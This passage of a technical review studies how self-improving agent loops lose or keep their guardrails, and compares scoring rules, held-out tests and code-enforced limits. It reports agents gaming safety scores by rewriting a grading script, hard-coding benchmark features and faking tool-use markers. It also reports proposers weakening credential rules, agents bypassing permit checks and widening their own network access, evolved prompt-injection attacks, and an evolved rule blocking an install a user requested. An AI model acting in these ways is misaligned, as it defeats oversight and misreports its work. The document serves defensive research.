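If a loop loses guardrails because its score ignores them, the obvious remedy is to add safety to the score. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark and running them on each new agent before it edits its successor. Each variant then has a success score and a safety score, and the developers have to decide how to use both to choose which variants survive.

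### Four rules and five variants

Suppose a loop has produced the five variants below. The figures are invented. Safety is the share of safety tests a variant passed. The last column is explained after the table.

| Variant | Task success | Safety | Average | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 65% | 40 points |
| B | 85% | 55% | 70% | 25 points |
| C | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 20 points |
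| D | 55% | 80% | 67.5% | 35 points |
| E | 65% | 60% | 62.5% | 25 points |

Capability-only selection would keep A.

A weighted sum scores each variant as αF + (1 − α)S, where F is task success, S is safety and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With equal weights, this is the average of F and S, and B scores highest. The weights determine how much extra success makes up for a loss of safety. When they are equal, one point of success makes up for one point of safety, so an edit that removes a guardrail still passes if it gains more success than it loses in safety.

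A hard threshold discards every variant below a minimum level of safety and then compares the rest on success. If the minimum is 75%, only D is left. This prevents higher success from making up for safety below the minimum, but it gives no credit for safety above it.

Pareto selection drops a variant only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. It drops E because C is better on both. A, B, C and D form the Pareto front, and someone has to choose between them later. Until then, all four, including A, can have offspring, so this rule does not stop an unsafe variant from founding a lineage.

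Decomposition divides the search into subproblems with different weights, and each subproblem keeps its own best variant. Harmony Harness, the method of Yu and colleagues, works this way. It first notes the best success and the best safety seen so far, here 90% and 80%. It then scores each variant by its larger weighted shortfall from those two values:

g = max{λ(90 − F), (1 − λ)(80 − S)}.

Lower scores are better. A subproblem with λ at ½ keeps C, because C is never more than 20 points short on either measure. A subproblem with λ at ¾ gives success more weight and keeps B, and one with λ at ¼ keeps D.

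C cannot win under any weighted sum, because it beats D only if α is above 0.5 and beats B only if α is below 0.4. Yu and colleagues' theoretical argument for decomposition is that a weighted sum can miss a whole region of reasonable compromises in this way.

### Practical difficulties with each rule

Checking whether a variant meets a safety threshold takes many tests. A variant that does harm 5% of the time will pass 20 tests in a row with probability 0.36, and it takes 59 tests to bring that probability below 0.05.

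The threshold's baseline also matters. If a gate lets each variant be one point less safe than its parent, 20 generations can lose 20 points. Shah and Kathrotia define their gate relative to the starting harness, and using that baseline for safety would limit the total loss to one point over any number of generations.

Pareto selection stops working when there are many measures. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide for users of its program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, recommends no more than three to five, because with more than that almost every program is best at something. If m measures are independent, the probability that one of two random variants beats the other on all of them is 2^(1−m), which is 50% for two measures, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. A developer who tracked ten kinds of harm as separate measures would therefore reject almost no variants.

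The score also cannot reward safety alone, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe. In *Evolution Under Fire*, an existing tool-filter defence cut successful attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 282 of 560 to 26, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 27 of 60 to 3. The paper's loop therefore uses a harness as a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the starting harness's successes.

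### The rules compared on secure code

Yu and colleagues tried several rules on the C and C++ tasks of SecRepoBench. The last column gives the share of solutions that were both functional and secure.

| Rule | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Hard constraint | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
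| Alternating between the two goals | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Full Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The last column is needed because the security-only run made ten more solutions in every hundred secure without increasing the number that were both secure and working.

The hard constraint improved security least. Yu and colleagues explain that evolution stops improving safety once a harness meets the threshold. This is evidence against using a threshold to build up security, but it is weaker evidence about whether a threshold can preserve guardrails, because the starting harness had hardly any to lose. A developer who only wants to keep existing protections may not mind that the rule doesn't reward further gains.

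Much of the full method's lead comes from two parts unrelated to scoring. The first edits tools, skills and control logic separately and keeps general mechanisms apart from fixes for one benchmark. The second plans a new workflow for every task. Decomposition without either part reached 63.3% in the last column, below the weighted sum. Separate editing raised this to 66.7%, and the planned workflows raised it to 76.7%.

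According to the paper, the weighted-sum run also had both extra parts. In that case, the like-for-like difference between the rules is 6.7 points, or two tasks out of 30, and the difference in security is 20 points, or six tasks. Yu and colleagues credit the combination, not the scoring rule alone.

These experiments barely tested the theoretical argument for decomposition, because better harnesses tended to improve function and security together. When the researchers ran decomposition alone, one harness in its last generation was best at both. We therefore still don't know how the rules compare when a guardrail lowers task success, as in the OpsSim experiments with a three-step limit.

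On another benchmark, CWEval, which has 357 programming problems, the evolved harness produced secure code for 89.4% of them, compared with 73.9% for a single attempt with the Claude Code harness. But the share of functional solutions fell slightly, from 91.9% to 89.9%.

### Keeping several trade-offs open

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) searched over scaffolds that combine several agents, using both capability and safety as objectives. In "blue" mode, the search raised scores on safety benchmarks by an average of 79.4% while capability stayed level or improved. If that is a relative increase, its importance depends on the starting score, since it would raise a score of 20% to about 36%, or a score of 50% to about 90%.

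In "red" mode, the search produced scaffolds that were vulnerable to attacks while it optimised capability. This shows that an agent can become more capable and less safe in the same search. But red mode represents the attacker's side, so it does not test what happens when a developer leaves safety out of the score.

*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pareto archive with a weighted sum. Its method improves an agent's instructions for one request at a time. The agent attempts the request, and an evaluator scores the attempt for task success, the quality of its steps and safety risk. A language model then writes three new sets of instructions, each aimed at improving one of these measures. After two rounds, the agent has made seven attempts. The method discards any that were less successful or riskier than the first, then picks from the rest mainly by the quality of their steps.

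The table gives average task scores and risk scores on 180 travel-planning requests. Higher task scores and lower risk scores are better.

| Choice | Qwen3-30B: task, risk | Gemma-4-31B: task, risk | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: task, risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.75, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.28 |
| Equal weighted sum | 0.55, 0.39 | 0.79, 0.21 | 0.64, 0.28 |
| Pareto archive | 0.59, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.21 | 0.73, 0.18 |
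| Safest of the archive method's attempts | 0.50, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.06 | 0.54, 0.02 |

With all three models, the archive did better on the task than the weighted sum, but it was clearly safer only with DeepSeek. Jiang and colleagues tested a single set of weights, so another set might have closed the gap. When they removed the archive from the Gemma runs, risk still fell by 0.079, compared with 0.096 with the archive.

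The bottom row shows how much safety was available and how much task score had to be given up for it. With Gemma and DeepSeek, the safest attempt scored about 0.1 lower on the task than the original agent. An archive lets a developer see this trade-off before choosing an attempt, whereas a weighted sum fixes it in advance.

One of the other methods in the comparison searched for task success alone, and risk did not rise noticeably. This is only weak evidence that such a search is harmless, because the same safety filter still applied to its final choice. The improvements also last for only one request, so nothing can build up over a lineage. Because the method judges safety after the agent has acted, it suits simulations better than work where an attempt could delete something before being discarded.

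### When the safety score rises and safety does not

Optimisers can game a safety score like any other. The clearest case is the run by Yu and colleagues that ended with insecure code getting perfect marks. The starting harness had produced working, secure solutions to 46.7% of the same 30 tasks.

The researchers had protected the grading in that run by keeping the agent in a container without network access and restoring the scoring files after each edit. When they removed these protections in a separate test, the agent rewrote the grading script. They blame the problem in the protected run on the acceptance rule, which relied on results from the same tasks whose grader output the proposer could read.

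A less dramatic version of the problem is probably more common. Yu and colleagues also ran the published code of the Darwin Gödel Machine with function and security combined into one reward. The share of secure solutions rose from 56.7% to 76.7% on the search tasks. On two sets of new tasks, it was the same as the starting harness's, at 66.7% and 46.7%. Some variants had hard-coded features of the search tasks. One treated every bug as a read beyond the end of a memory block, reached through the same text-decoding step. This was correct for enough of the search tasks to raise the score, but it didn't help on other tasks.

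Harmony Harness kept more of its gain, with security rising by 36.6 points on the search tasks and by 20 points on tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. Even so, judging by the search score alone would have overestimated the improvement by almost a factor of two.

The hallucination experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) had a similar outcome. The model sometimes wrote as though it had used a tool when it had not. The researchers detected this by adding markers to the log at each real tool use, then checking whether the model's text imitated them. One variant scored highly without solving the problem, while another actually reduced the false reports to some extent.

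The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent while it edited itself. Gaming became more frequent when they left the code visible, but even with the code hidden, the agent could find a change that satisfied the test and missed its purpose.

### Held-out tests

Developers can reduce these problems by dividing the safety tests into three groups. The proposer reads the results of one group, the gate uses another, and nobody uses the third until the search is over. The third group is needed because choosing the best of many variants on the gate's tests also selects for luck. If 20 variants would each pass 80% of safety tests in the long run, the highest scorer on a batch of 30 tests will pass about 92%.

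The tests should also differ in form. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether the same questions came with multiple-choice answers. On one bias benchmark, a model scored 90% with the options and 99% without them. Grading also matters, because replacing the language model judge with a search for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. A loop that selected on such a search could raise its safety score by getting the agent to use those phrases.

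Gringras also warns against merging different safety tests into one number. On questions that test for flattery, splitting each task among several model calls made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An average over models or benchmarks can hide changes of that size. Keeping the tests separate is in tension with Google Cloud's advice to use few measures. One compromise is to select on a few combined scores and give each serious harm its own threshold.

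### New attacks and old variants

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative once the agents pass it, so *Evolution Under Fire* evolves the tests as well. The method starts with a harness that completes the user's task and resists the malicious instruction hidden in the material it reads. A language model rewrites that instruction, and the method keeps the new version only if the attack succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task. This excludes attacks that make the agent crash or give up.

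The search found 82 such attacks for one benchmark, AgentDyn. Of these, 43 also succeeded against all four other harnesses the researchers tried, which means that many of the attacks exploited general weaknesses.

The researchers then continued the search for better harnesses twice from the same point, once with the new attacks and once without. The best harness from the search with them let through 17 of the benchmark's 560 original attacks. In the search without them, the best harness that was at least as useful let through 146.

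That comparison favours the new attacks, because the winning harness set the standard of usefulness. When harnesses only had to achieve 80% of the starting harness's successes, the search without new attacks found one that let through 32 or fewer attacks, while the search with new attacks found four. Both searches used the 560 attacks for selection, so these are not results on held-out tests. An equally large set of attacks generated by fixed rules led to the same 3% attack success rate, although the resulting harness was less useful. Much of the safety benefit may therefore come from having more varied attacks, whether or not they adapt to the agent.

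When the tests change, the loop also has to retest the variants in its archive. Otherwise it compares old scores on easy tests with new scores on hard ones, and an old variant with a weak guardrail can look like the best parent. *Evolution Under Fire* runs the new attacks on the archived harnesses that are still useful enough to breed from. This can take a lot of compute, since testing 40 variants against 82 attacks requires 3,280 runs.

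The archive is worth keeping because it lets the search return to earlier harnesses. In the same paper, a search that always edited its latest harness lowered the attack success rate to 28.0%, but the rate had risen to 44.1% by the end. A search that could return to any suitable earlier harness reached 9.3% with the same number of edits.

### Harms without a test

The covariance from the Price equation shows what a safety term can and cannot do. With a weighted sum w = αF + (1 − α)S, the effect of selection on guardrail i depends on

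Cov(w, gᵢ) = α Cov(F, gᵢ) + (1 − α) Cov(S, gᵢ).

If guardrail i prevents a harm that the safety tests cover, the last term is positive and can outweigh a loss of task success. If no test depends on the guardrail, the last term is zero unless the guardrail is linked by chance to others. Selection then acts on the guardrail in the same direction as before, but more weakly. For example, a loop that scores the security of code does not protect a rule about other people's passwords.

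The term is also close to zero for a guardrail when another guardrail does the same job. This is why even the large harm audit by So and colleagues left most harnesses with a margin of only 1. All four scoring rules share this weakness.

Developers can look for such gaps before they start a loop. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) applies mutation testing to agents by planting faults in their configurations. Because an agent's conversations vary from run to run, a fault counts as caught only if the results differ by more than chance would explain. The same method works for guardrails. The developer can delete each one in turn and check whether the safety score falls, then repeat the test with overlapping guardrails removed together.

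If the safety tests miss the deletion of a guardrail, the developer can add a test for the harm it prevented. But some harms are too rare or too dangerous to test, and there are others that no one has thought of. Guardrails against these harms have to be kept where the proposer cannot edit them.

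## Keeping guardrails out of the optimiser's reach

Developers can also protect a guardrail by preventing the proposer from changing it. In the Price equation, let gᵢ again be 1 while guardrail i is intact. If no edit can touch the guardrail, gᵢ is 1 in every variant. The covariance of gᵢ with the score is then zero and edits cannot lower gᵢ, so the guardrail stays intact however much it reduces task success. This works even for harms that nobody can test for, but developers have to know which parts to protect.

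### Resetting the safety text after each edit

The simplest method is to let the proposer write anything and then restore the safety text. In four of their free-form AppWorld loops, So and colleagues did this by resetting the credential rules and the line naming each note's owner to the parent's wording before testing each variant. If nothing else had changed, they discarded the variant.

All four final harnesses kept the original safety text. They solved 72.5% of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 60% for harnesses from the free-form greedy loops and 40% for the starting harness. With so few loops, the lead over the greedy loops could be due to chance, but freezing the safety text did not visibly reduce the agents' task success.

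One of the four harnesses nevertheless gained a tip, outside the frozen text, against spending steps on "extra profile/account checks" unless a specific error occurred. This discourages the account check that the frozen rules require. A keyword search missed the tip, but an automated judge caught it. DeepSeek still misused no credentials. The weaker Qwen3-30B misused them in 1 of 40 runs with each of three of the four harnesses, and in none with the starting harness.

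So and colleagues suggest locking every instruction about credentials, accounts or identity, rather than just one section of the prompt. Locking only the credential rules would not have prevented the misuse in the GEPA runs, because the conflicting instruction was in the note template.

### Checking that an edited guardrail still works

Freezing a guardrail also blocks harmless rewordings and improvements. A looser method lets the proposer edit the guardrail but tests whether the new version still behaves like the original. *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026) proposes such a test, called a semantic floor. Testing behaviour matters because a guardrail can remain in the harness but no longer do its job, like the rewritten path check that accepted every path.

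So and colleagues projected the effect in AppWorld of a floor that requires each variant to do harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. No harness became unprotected over 64 generations, but within eight the average margin had fallen from 2 to about 1 and the projected rate of misuse with Qwen3-30B was 28%. This floor tests the harness as a whole, so masked deletions pass. Testing each safeguard alone would reveal more, as it did with the reworded account check.

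A language model can also compare the old and new wording. When So and colleagues replayed 42 edits to safety text, their judge would have blocked 27 of the 29 that relaxed a check, including all seven that the gates had accepted. These figures partly reflect agreement between two automated judges, because the researchers confirmed by hand only the relaxations among the accepted edits. The judge did much worse on GEPA's rewrites of the credential rules. Most of its flags there were false alarms, and it passed the template change that preceded the misuse.

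### Removing each safeguard in turn

To preserve backup safeguards, So and colleagues built a gate that tests what happens if one safeguard fails. A variant must first solve more tasks than its parent. If the edit changed safety text, the gate then runs 30 trap tasks for each safeguard, with only that safeguard removed. It accepts the variant only if the agent does harm in at most 5% of each set of runs, which means at most one of the 30. It rejects any variant that has fewer than two safeguards.

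With planted deletions in AppWorld, none of the six loops ended unprotected, whereas five of the six did under the greedy gate. The final harnesses solved about as many ordinary tasks as those from the greedy loops, and misuse with Qwen3-30B was 3.7%, compared with 48%. The large harm audit described earlier used a similar number of test runs and left misuse at 21%.

If the tests made no errors, this gate would never accept deleting a whole safeguard when that would reduce the margin below 2. In practice the average margin fell to 1.33, because a harness with a true harm rate of 10% still has a 0.18 probability of passing a 30-run test. When the tests used Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the gate accepted no deletions.

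The gate was costly in the three-step version of OpsSim, where the safeguards take up steps that the agent needs for its work:

| Method | Loops that ended unprotected | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy gate | 5 of 6 | 100% |
| Only the rule to ask the owner is frozen | 0 of 6 | 94.6% |
| Each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 64.6% |
| Starting harness, never edited | – | 27% |

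The rule to ask the owner was enough on its own to protect the agent, but the gate required the agent to be safe without it too. The final harnesses therefore kept three safeguards, and success was 35 percentage points lower than under the greedy gate. Freezing only the ask-the-owner rule lowered success by only 5 points, but did not guarantee a backup.

The gate also missed weakened wording. In all three free-form loops that used it, the proposer weakened the rule that a login must match the requesting user's. The gate rejected only 1 of the 17 variants that had solved more tasks than their parents. The other safeguards probably masked the effect of the change, since at least two remained in place during every test. Misuse with Qwen3-30B was still low, at 0.8%.

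### A separate loop for safety rules

Guardrails sometimes need to change, for example when a new kind of attack appears. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, let a loop edit the safety rules but gave it a different goal from the usual one. SHE divides the harness into four parts:

- a system prompt with general instructions
- a bank of specific safety rules
- a memory of failures that earlier edits did not resolve
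- a tool policy that determines which actions to allow or block.

A language model reads the records of unsafe runs, decides which part was responsible and proposes a limited edit to it. SHE first checks that the edit isn't a trick to please the evaluator and doesn't needlessly remove an ability. It then tests the new harness. If S is the safety score and U is usefulness on tasks, the new harness replaces the best one so far only if

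S(new) > S(best) and U(new) ≥ U(best).

Under this rule, extra task success cannot make up for a measured loss of safety. Deleting a redundant guardrail should also fail on its own, because it leaves safety unchanged. But a deletion could still pass by luck, since the rule includes no significance test, or as part of a set of edits that improves safety overall.

Qu and colleagues ran SHE for 20 rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent and GPT-5.5 as both editor and judge. They used 15 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench for the search and another 185 for the final test. They ran each task without an attack and under five kinds of attack. The table also includes SafeHarness, an existing set of fixed safety checks.

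| Harness | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | Attack success rate | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.9% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| SafeHarness | 42.8% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| SHE before evolution | 25.7% | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| SHE after evolution | 19.8% | 5.5% | 47.6% |

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the starting harness, which the researchers designed by hand. Evolution lowered the rate by another 3 points and made the agent considerably more useful under attack. Because the editor also serves as the judge, its changes might improve only the scores it gives. But evolution also helped on AgentHarm, a different benchmark with a different judge, where it cut the harm score from 19.8% to 9.8% and raised refusals of harmful requests from 78.4% to 86.4%.

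The researchers also used the evolved harness with Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7 without further changes. They report that it improved safety compared with no defence and kept a similar balance between safety and usefulness. A developer could combine SHE with an ordinary improvement loop that cannot access the four safety parts, but Qu and colleagues did not test this.

### Enforcing limits in code

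All these methods still protect text that a model has to follow. The strongest option is to enforce a limit in code that the proposer cannot edit. If the operating system in the path-check example had also confined the agent's account to its workspace, the proposer could still have rewritten the check in the file tool. But the agent would have failed to read the shared folder, so the edit would not have raised the score.

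*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes three such checks, which the researchers kept fixed while they varied other parts of a harness. One rejects any path that leads outside the project, including through a link. Another blocks changes to any file that the agent has not read in the current session. The last classifies each action as allowed, forbidden or requiring permission.

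Developers have found that enforcing a rule in code often works when writing it down does not. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Tax on the Happy Path*, describes months of watching coding agents read a rule, acknowledge it and then break it. Meiklejohn replaced the rule with an automatic check that blocked code changes without a valid permit. Shah and Kathrotia tested a written rule forbidding agents to finish a task without checking the work. With the rule in place, unchecked finishes on one set of 20 tasks rose from three to six. With a harness that enforced the check in code, there were none.

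*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) provides a larger test, using an agent that could change its own settings, including where it could write files and who could contact it. In one request, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. The quickest solution was to open the agent to the whole local network, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in five of six attempts.

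The researchers compared written prohibitions with a check in the settings tool that refused changes to six protected settings. Some requests only described a goal, while others named the change. The table gives the number of requests after which Luna had saved a forbidden change:

| Protection | Request describes a goal | Request names the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt that names the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
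| Prompt that describes the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Check in code | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only when the request used language similar to the prompt's. Including both prompts reduced the number of forbidden changes to 4 in 36 requests, compared with 12 without protection in the same run. The code check worked however the request was worded. Across two models and two versions of the tool descriptions, the agents attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. Without those attempts, the absence of saved changes would not be evidence that the check worked.

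These agents were serving users, not taking part in an improvement loop, but the result also applies to a proposer that reads "permission denied" in a log and looks for a way around it. The check has a serious gap because it covers only one tool. An agent with a command shell can edit the settings file directly, and the rules allowed the agent to enable a shell for itself.

### What builders recommend

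*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a gate an agent can loosen or delete is just "another object of optimization". It lists several ways to protect the gate, including external approval, fixed monitors and limits in hardware, and notes that each has weaknesses. Shah and Kathrotia extend their advice on grading scripts and logs to permissions, arguing that an editable harness should never control its own permissions.

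Xu gave the proposer almost complete freedom to edit the harness but kept a fixed interface underneath it that calls the model, executes commands and records every run. The agent also had no control over the sandboxes, the network limits or the check that edits affect only the harness. Xu recommends that anyone deploying such a system keep safeguards outside the harness and review the evolved code before use. The experiments hardly tested this advice, because the 49-line starting harness had few protections to lose.

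A simple rule can determine which changes need a person's approval. Let P(h) be the set of files, network addresses and programs that harness h can reach. Shah and Kathrotia say that an edited harness must never give itself broader access than its parent had:

P(hₜ₊₁) ⊆ P(hₜ).

If every edit obeys this rule, no later harness can reach anything that the starting harness could not. The agent that needed sample orders from a shared folder would then have to ask a person for access, and the person could allow it to read only that folder.

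Reviewing changes to written rules takes more judgement. In three groups of free-form loops, the judge used by So and colleagues flagged 33 of 191 tested variants, so a reviewer who read only those would read about one in six. But the judge did not flag GEPA's template change, so it would be safer to read every instruction that affects the protected action, wherever it appears in the harness.

Some checks can run automatically before each release. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system in which each new capability must pass tests that the developers specified in advance. The system also rechecks a fixed set of safety properties at every release. One such property is that no action takes effect without a token from a separate control layer. Shah and Kathrotia add that developers should retest archived harnesses whenever they tighten the safety rules.

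Changing the model also requires a new audit, even if every guardrail stays the same. With all four AppWorld safeguards intact, Qwen3-8B still misused credentials in 17.5% of runs, while DeepSeek never did. Freezing the text had preserved the instructions, but Qwen3-8B did not reliably follow them. Shah and Kathrotia also point out that new weights can make old checks obsolete, so the audit may identify rules to remove as well as add.

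### When the protected rule is wrong

Freezing a safeguard also preserves its flaws. In the OpsSim example, freezing all four safeguards would have kept the agent safe but left it solving only 27% of ordinary tasks. Freezing only the rule that tells the agent to ask the owner was far better, but So and colleagues knew which rule to choose only because they had measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations. The choice also depends on the model, since no single OpsSim safeguard was enough with Qwen3-8B.

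*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a precise measure of how much a gate gets in the way. It defines utility loss as

U(g) = P(g alters the action | the proposed action complies with the policy).

A gate is "transparent" if it never blocks or changes an action in a run that fully complies with the policy. Transparency measures errors in enforcing the policy, not errors in the policy itself. If the written policy forbids a folder the agent legitimately needs, a path check that blocks the folder can still have a utility loss of zero. Developers therefore also need to count the legitimate tasks that fail because of a rule.

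SHE produced a debatable rule of this kind. A user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone. The evolved harness lets the agent recommend apps but blocks it from installing one. Qu and colleagues treat this as an improvement because their safety target forbids the agent to install apps on a user's behalf, but a user who asked for the installation might disagree. The rule would also be hard for SHE to reverse, because an edit that only removes an unnecessary restriction does not raise the safety score.

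Automated tests can also miss the damage that a new rule does. In a later stage of Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one type of task in the GAIA2 benchmark impossible, and the score fell from 47 to 38. The older tasks that Xu had mixed in to catch such problems happened to include none of that type. Developers who froze a harness at that point would preserve the mistake.

Fixed checks need maintenance too. Meiklejohn reports nine ways in which agents bypassed the permit check or the check broke or blocked itself, and each required a repair. The check by Hossain and Mahmud blocks most changes to protected settings, even those that would make the limits stricter, because the tool cannot always determine whether a new value is narrower or wider. It also blocks requests the owner makes in conversation, because the tool cannot distinguish the owner from a stranger. An owner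 who wants wider limits has to edit the file directly.

Developers may not know in advance everything they need to protect. After the experiment, Hossain and Mahmud expanded their list from six settings to nine categories. As a second defence, the tool refuses to change any setting that a developer has not explicitly made editable, so forgetting a setting causes inconvenience instead of weakening security.

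A harness could work the same way, with the proposer allowed to edit only the parts on a list. Xu objects that such lists exclude mechanisms nobody has thought of. They also protect written instructions less than they protect settings. Most developers would make the task tips editable, and the advice against account checks appeared in those tips.
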